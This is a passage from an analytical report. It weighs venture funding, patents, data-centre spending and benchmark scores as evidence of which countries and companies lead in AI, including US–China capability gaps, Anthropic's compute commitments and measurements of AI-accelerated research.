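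Data-centre announcements overlap in the same way. OpenAI signed a $300 billion contract with the cloud company Oracle in September 2025, but the capacity is for Stargate, which had already announced plans to spend up to $500 billion.

### Whether the money is circular

Critics call these deals circular because a supplier that finances its own customers can make demand for its products look stronger than it is. The developer's funding and the supplier's sales then rise together, and could fall together. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, describes a related danger, which is that Anthropic owes much of its future computing bill whether or not it uses the computing power, while many of its customers can cut their spending or leave with little notice. The company acknowledges in its prospectus that it "must grow our customer base and expand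 revenue rapidly" to meet these commitments.

The companies reply that they are struggling to keep up with real demand. Anthropic said when it announced the Amazon deal that its annualised revenue had risen from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion, and that consumer growth was making its service less reliable at peak hours. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said of new AI capacity that "customers are gobbling it up" (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). AWS sales grew 39 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

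Even if Amazon pays out the full $33 billion, at least $77 billion of the $110 billion minimum must come from customers or other investors, so the simplest version of the charge, that Amazon's money merely returns to Amazon, does not fit Anthropic well. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, nearly as much as Amazon's total investment since 2023. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, so little of the investors' money had yet gone to suppliers.

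Kahn's concern is harder to dismiss because Anthropic's commitments have grown so large. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports the total from an amended filing, but only $70.7 billion of it falls due in the 12 months from the end of September 2026. The total would therefore overstate current effort nearly 13 times. But even the $70.7 billion is more than four times Anthropic's revenue for the first half of the year, so the company is counting on continued rapid growth.

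Venture figures leave out some supplier finance. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom, which makes AI chips with Google, has agreed to finance Anthropic's chip rent through notes worth $42 billion. Interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. At 9 percent a year, $10 billion of postponed rent would grow to about $15.4 billion in five years. Databases that exclude loans miss this money, although it pays for computing just as money from a share sale would.

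AI companies that compete also invest in and supply one another, so a rise in the money passing between them may reflect cooperation as much as rivalry. Google competes with Anthropic in AI models, but it has bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares this year and will receive at least $121.3 billion from it for computing. OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, has committed to use about two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. Anthropic also rents computing power from SpaceX, which owns xAI. SpaceX's prospectus lists one agreement at $1.25 billion a month, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors.

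Owning shares in Anthropic does not give its suppliers Amazon and Google control of the company. Anthropic's agreements limit Amazon to 12 percent of the company and Google to 14.99 percent, though each investor can waive its own limit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its strategic partners mainly hold nonvoting shares. A supplier's investment in a developer is therefore poor evidence that the two act as a single competitor.

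### Capital spending by large companies

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect their capital spending to total $720–740 billion in 2026, much of it on data centres. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion.

Some of this spending, such as Amazon's on robots and satellites, has nothing to do with AI models. Still, the four companies spent about $305 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with the $355.9 billion that all American AI companies raised in venture funding. In the third quarter their spending rose by 22 percent to more than $210 billion while worldwide venture funding fell, so someone who followed only the venture figures would have concluded that effort was declining.

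Stanford HAI reports that Google spent more than $150 billion in 2025, but Alphabet's accounts for that year show about $91 billion. The higher figure accompanies a Citi Research chart that extends into 2026, so it may include a forecast.

Including capital spending changes the comparison of companies more than any other correction. Alphabet is missing from the venture figures, but its planned capital spending for 2026 exceeds the $122 billion that OpenAI raised early in the year. Alphabet no longer pays for all of this spending from its operations. In the third quarter, it spent $51.4 billion on capital projects, which was 121 percent of the cash its business generated (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). It also sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes.

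But Google rents part of its computing capacity to Anthropic and other customers, so Alphabet's capital spending doesn't measure how much it puts into its own models. Adding that spending to Anthropic's computing costs would also count some of the same machines twice. A better comparison of developers would use the computing power each one uses for research and training, which few of them disclose.

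In a comparison of states, capital spending would add far more to the American total than public contracts do. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Tencent also build their own data centres, so a fair comparison would have to count their spending too. The resulting American-to-Chinese ratio could be larger or smaller than 23, depending on how much of each company's spending counts as AI and where it builds.

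### Companies on the stock market

Stock-market listings can also distort comparisons between countries. Two Chinese developers of large models, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. China's private funding total excludes any money they have raised from public investors since then, while the American total for the first half of 2026 still included OpenAI and Anthropic. This makes the Chinese figure look smaller relative to the American one, even though all four companies develop similar products.

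The distortion will reverse if the two American companies complete their own listings. Without those companies, the American total for the first half of 2026 would have been about $138 billion instead of $355.9 billion. A future report could therefore show the gap between the countries narrowing sharply even if neither country's spending had changed.

Stanford HAI's broader measure of corporate investment includes public offerings, but not all the money raised in them is new money for AI. In Anthropic's planned offering, some existing shareholders will sell shares, and the company will receive none of that money. Google also has an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares at the offering price. If it uses the option, the private financing it has promised will shrink by up to the same amount. An analyst who had already counted that promise as private investment would then count the money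 again as part of the offering.

Listing on a stock exchange makes companies disclose more, but their accounts need careful reading. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, of which $72.4 billion came from revaluing loans and other financial agreements rather than from spending. The revaluation was mostly due to the rise in the company's own value.

A prospectus can also contain direct evidence of rivalry. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve its AI, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. Companies have legal reasons to describe every serious risk in a prospectus, so the passage may exaggerate the pressure. Still, it links Anthropic's spending to competition over self-improving AI, which a funding total cannot do.

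## Comparison with measured AI capability

The countries and companies that lead in AI patents do not have the most capable models, so patents don't show who is closest to general AI. Funding is a better indicator, but anyone relying on venture records in early 2025 would have missed DeepSeek, and those records now give a high rank to a company that had released no model by late August 2026.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

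The best American models are still ahead of the best Chinese ones, but estimates of the lead vary widely. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one index, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tests models for the US government. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports scores from Artificial Analysis, a company with its own index. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports figures from Bloomberg Intelligence. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) appeared in China Daily, a state-run newspaper.

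The table also includes two personal judgements made after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. One is from Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*. The other is from Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

| Source | Comparison | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Lynch (Arena ranking) | Best models, March 2026 | 2.7% |
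| Bloomberg Intelligence | Best models, June 2026 | 6% |
| China Daily | Best models, October 2026 | about 3% |
| Epoch AI | Average since 2023 | 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 months |
| Mowshowitz | Kimi K3, July 2026 | at least 4 months, probably 6 |
| Fedasiuk | Kimi K3, July 2026 | "a matter of weeks" |
| Artificial Analysis | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 11 to 12 points |

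The percentages are the hardest figures to interpret. Arena shows people two anonymous answers to the same prompt, asks which they prefer, and turns the votes into ratings, much as chess federations rate players. On a chess-style scale, a model with *D* more points than another should win this share of the votes between them:

1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

If the leader's rating is about 1,500, a 2.7 percent lead is roughly 40 points, and voters would prefer the leader about 56 percent of the time. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so subtracting 500 points from every rating would turn the same 40 points into a 4 percent lead without changing how often voters prefer the leader. Percentages from different tests are not comparable either. Bloomberg Intelligence put the average gap at 10 to 15 percent over roughly the same year in which Arena showed 2.7 percent.

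The gap is easier to understand in months. Analysts take a Chinese model's score and look up when an American model first reached it. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3 on Epoch AI's index in September 2025. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score in April, so the lag was about five months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) shows that the size of the gap also depends on how it is defined. Another definition is how long China will take to match today's best American model, which nobody can know yet.

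A lag measured in months can also shrink while the gap in ability stays about the same. In December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, almost 9 points above Qwen3-Max and about eight months ahead of it. For 2026, Epoch AI compares closed models with open-weight ones, the strongest of which have recently been Chinese. It finds an average gap of 8 points but a lag of only four months. The lag was shorter because frontier models were improving faster. The scores are also imprecise, with Epoch AI giving Qwen3-Max a range of 139.8 to 153.2.

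The size of the gap also depends on the skill. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models in Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). In the same month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest leading models at cybersecurity tasks. CAISI has a stake in the result because part of its role is to help secure American leadership in AI. However, UK AISI also took part in the cybersecurity tests, and the average lag Epoch AI found is close to CAISI's eight months.

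### What patents and investment would have predicted

China received 74.2 percent of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, but the United States leads on capability tests. Ranking the two countries by private investment also puts the United States first, but its 23-fold advantage in investment suggests a much larger lead than the tests show.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, provide a way to estimate how long. They developed the method behind Epoch AI's index and used it to measure how quickly training becomes more efficient. Epoch AI summarises the result as needing about six times less computing power each year to reach the same capability. Suppose that two countries know the same methods, but one has 23 times as much computing power for training. If both budgets stay constant, the poorer country reaches the richer one's present level after

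log 23 / log 6 = 1.75 years

or 21 months. If both budgets also quadruple every year, the lag falls to about 12 months. Most of the measured lags are between four and eight months.

This calculation is crude because private investment is not the same as computing power. It also leaves out Chinese state money and what big companies in both countries spend in-house. The mismatch likely has other causes too. Much of the money raised in 2025 had probably not yet produced a model by early 2026, since data centres take time to build, and Chinese developers may benefit from American spending.

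tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into two parts. The homegrown part comes from domestic chips, researchers and data. The part derived from the United States comes from smuggled chips, espionage, returning researchers and distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. They argue that policymakers should ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. If distillation matters a great deal, Chinese models would also slow, and today's gap would make China look closer to building general AI on its own than it is.

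Changes in the investment gap match changes in the capability gap no better than their levels do. The American advantage in private investment roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, yet the capability gap measured by Bloomberg Intelligence narrowed from 9 percent in May 2026 to 6 percent in June. That gap may have widened since, because American companies have released several stronger models. In July, Kimi K3 trailed only two models on Artificial Analysis's index, but by December its successor was 11 to 12 points behind the leaders.

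### The developers of the strongest models

In November 2026 Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third, according to its post *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. The table compares these three companies with several Chinese developers, the start-up Safe Superintelligence and SoftBank. The patent figures are WIPO's counts for generative AI.

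| Company | Patents | Money | Independent assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not in top 25 | $141 billion raised in total | First |
| OpenAI | 35 filings | $122 billion raised in early 2026 | Second |
| Alphabet (Google) | 1,083 families | $195–205 billion of capital spending expected in 2026 | Third |
| Moonshot AI | Not in top 25 | At least $1 billion raised in the second quarter of 2026 | 11 to 12 points behind the leaders |
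| Z.ai | Not in top 25 | Listed in January 2026 | Behind the US frontier in July 2026 (CAISI) |
| DeepSeek | Not in top 25 | $7.4 billion reportedly raised in June 2026 | About 8 months behind in April 2026 (CAISI) |
| Safe Superintelligence | Not in top 25 | $7 billion raised in total | No public model by late August 2026 |
| SoftBank | 2,985 families | Large investor in OpenAI | No leading model |

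Patent ownership gives almost no indication of which of these companies has a strong model. Alphabet is the only one of WIPO's 25 largest patent owners that has developed a top-three model. SoftBank, the largest owner, has no leading model.

Funding is a much better guide to AI capability than patents are. The developers of the three best models have all had tens or hundreds of billions of dollars to spend, and no company in the table with less than $10 billion of recorded funding has a model as good. But three companies are a small sample, and successful companies also attract more money. Anthropic raised most of its $141 billion after it had competitive models.

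CAISI reports that Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion when it listed in January 2026 to $65 billion in mid-July, about 620 times its 2025 revenue of $105 million. Between those dates, its GLM-5.2 model reached the top of a worldwide coding ranking. Investors were probably reacting at least partly to public results like this one. If so, the valuation added little information beyond the test results.

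*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American leaders with a changing group of dozens of Chinese laboratories. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI have each been the Chinese company to watch at different times. National patent or investment totals could not have shown which company would be next.

### DeepSeek before and after it raised money

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Lynch reports that it briefly matched the top American model that February, but on Epoch AI's index R1 scored 139.3, slightly below the 141.0 for OpenAI's o3-mini, which came out 11 days later. Either way, a little-known company was close to the frontier, and the shock wiped $1 trillion off American technology shares, according to Gul.

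Neither venture funding nor patents gave much warning of DeepSeek's R1, since the company was still relying on its founder's hedge fund and is missing from WIPO's patent ranking. If DeepSeek had first filed a patent application on the day it released R1, the application would normally have become public 18 months later, around 20 July 2026, four days after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.

DeepSeek reportedly raised $7.4 billion in June 2026, 17 months after it released R1. By then it was probably further behind the frontier than it had been at R1's release, since CAISI had put its V4 Pro model about eight months behind in April. Judged by outside funding, DeepSeek would have looked insignificant until after it had fallen back from its closest point to the lead.

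DeepSeek's case does not show that a developer can reach the frontier cheaply, because hedge fund money buys the same chips as venture capital and DeepSeek could draw on methods that richer companies had already developed. The case is stronger evidence against using venture records to measure capability than against using funding in general. The new funding may also improve models that DeepSeek has yet to release.

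### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), started by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, raised one of the two $5 billion rounds of the third quarter of 2026. Chen (2026) reports in *Nvidia's $5 Billion Bet on Ilya Sutskever* that the company had gone two years without publishing a model or selling a product. On 26 August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put its total funding at $7 billion and said a first product might be near.

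The company planned from the start to skip intermediate products, so its lack of releases does not prove a lack of progress. Sutskever believes the usual approach of building ever larger language models is bringing diminishing returns, and he wants to find a different way for machines to learn. Outsiders cannot test unreleased models, so funding is one of the few public signals available for a laboratory like this.

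The chip maker Nvidia, which reportedly supplied the $5 billion, invested after a rare look inside SSI's laboratory and seems to have concluded that the research was promising. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI expects to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months.

But Nvidia also had a commercial reason to invest. *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (Yu, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that Safe Superintelligence had relied mainly on Google's chips and that the deal moved it to Nvidia's. The article values Safe Superintelligence at about $32 billion and notes that Nvidia made a similar arrangement with another young laboratory, Thinking Machines Lab. A chip supplier can gain a customer and keep it from a competitor even if the customer's research fails. The investment is therefore moderate evidence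 that Safe Superintelligence has a promising idea, and weak evidence that it is near general AI.

### What money can buy

The case for treating funding as a signal of capability is strongest for the largest developers. Training a leading model takes enormous numbers of chips and some of the world's most expensive researchers, which a company can't get without money. Large investors can also ask to see unreleased models, sales figures and research plans. If they keep investing at higher prices after seeing them, their investment may be evidence of something the public cannot observe.

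How much capability the money buys is less certain. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that recent gains in capability have come mainly from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more computing power. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and outside estimates had usually been too high. backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes the later stages of training. Because Kaplan says only "most" models, Anthropic's strongest may have used more.

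In Epoch AI's data, training compute and capability are loosely linked. The compute figures are estimates, and Epoch AI labels those for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative.

| Model | Released | Training operations | Epoch AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 125.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 138.7 |
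| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145.1 |

Grok 3 used nearly 90 times as much computing power as DeepSeek-R1 and scored about the same. This comparison is extreme, partly because DeepSeek had trained R1 specifically to reason step by step. A fairer comparison is with Kimi K2 Thinking, another reasoning model, which used only 5 percent more computing power than R1 and scored almost 6 points higher ten months later. Most of that improvement must have come from better methods or better data, possibly including the outputs of other companies' models.

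Kaplan's account weakens the link between funding and capability but does not remove it. Researchers find better methods by running many experiments, which also require chips, and Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A well-funded company can therefore use its money to improve its chances of finding new methods, but it cannot guarantee success.

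Methods also spread to other developers, while a data centre stays with its owner. At Ho and colleagues' rate of progress, a developer eight months behind the leader needs about 30 percent of the leader's computing power to reach the same level, and one a year behind needs about 17 percent. Funding should therefore be a better indicator of who can afford to lead than of how far behind everyone else will be.

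### Different time scales

Four leading models appeared within four weeks in late 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 13 November, Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of the four on Epoch AI's index. If the companies first filed patent applications for these models at release, those applications would normally become public in May and June 2027. The pace was similar in late 2026, when Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks.

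Patents describe past research, while funding more often reflects what a company hopes to do next. Safe Superintelligence raised money in July 2026 to pay for computing power it expected to add over the following year, so a model trained with all of that computing power could hardly appear before 2027. Comparing patents, funding and model scores from the same year therefore mixes past research, future plans and current performance.

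Matching the dates of spending and results would help but is hard. The delay between them varies by company, and a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency can make last year's budget a poor predictor of how capable this year's model is. There are also far too few developers near the frontier to estimate the typical delay with any confidence.

### Benchmarks and real work

Tests of what models can do are more direct evidence of how near general AI is than patents or funding, but no single test covers general AI. Ho and colleagues point out that a bad model and a terrible one may both score zero on a difficult benchmark. Good and excellent models may likewise both score close to the maximum. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems' scores on a test of reproducing research results rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later.

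Epoch AI's index deals with this problem by linking easy and hard benchmarks. Ho and colleagues give each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and choose values that best fit the formula

score = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, the method can compare two that have never taken the same one. But no point on the scale corresponds to general AI, so a rising score shows progress without showing how much remains.

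Developers can also choose tests that favor their own models. By scaling01's count, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot AI published for Kimi K3. Yet Artificial Analysis ranked the OpenAI model higher, and Mowshowitz suspects that Kimi K3 does better on benchmarks than in practical use.

Controlled tests can also overstate how well AI performs in practice. Stanford HAI reports that robots succeeded at 89.4 percent of tasks in one software simulation but only 12 percent in real households. By contrast, AI agents' success rate on a test of ordinary computer work rose from about 12 percent to 66.3 percent, within 6 points of human performance.

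The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring economic usefulness. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

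A sixteenfold rise in 13 months is much stronger evidence of progress towards general AI than any rise in patents or funding. Fable 5.2 scored twice as high as another model from the same company, a difference that company-level funding figures could not show. However, the projects are all work that a freelancer can do on a computer, and the best model still falls short of a professional on more than half of them.

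### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI systems can do much of the work of improving AI, general AI could arrive sooner than past trends suggest. Public benchmarks cannot show whether this is happening, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of this acceleration probably comes from AI's help with the research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers move faster, and METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.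 Readers therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement, although METR had far better access than other outsiders and disclosed where the redactions affected its conclusions.

OpenAI published its own figures later that month in *Research acceleration* (2026). Its agents completed an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users. An average over such different tasks can rise while one kind of work still delays the whole process.

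In a September interview, *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI doubted that the figures published by then were strong evidence of imminent, self-sustaining acceleration. OpenAI had shown that its researchers' spending on its coding tool was doubling every month. Denain thought the researchers were probably getting a lot of value from the tool, but noted that some might just have switched from ChatGPT. The November reports answer part of this objection, because METR estimated the speed of progress itself and OpenAI measured completed tasks rather than spending. They do not show whether the acceleration will sustain itself.

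Pretraining loss gives a longer record. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text one piece at a time, and its loss is lower when it gives higher probability to the pieces that actually follow. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their loss curves. From OpenAI's data, METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

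Loss saturates more slowly than a typical benchmark, but Kaplan notes that it does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A company could make large gains at that stage without any change in its loss. No one knows what level of loss would correspond to general AI.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers regularly publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how they divide their computing power. The data on computing power could also help measure rivalry by showing whether developers move chips to research when a competitor catches up. For now, Anthropic has published only a snapshot of its own figures, and detecting that shift would require regular data from several competing developers.
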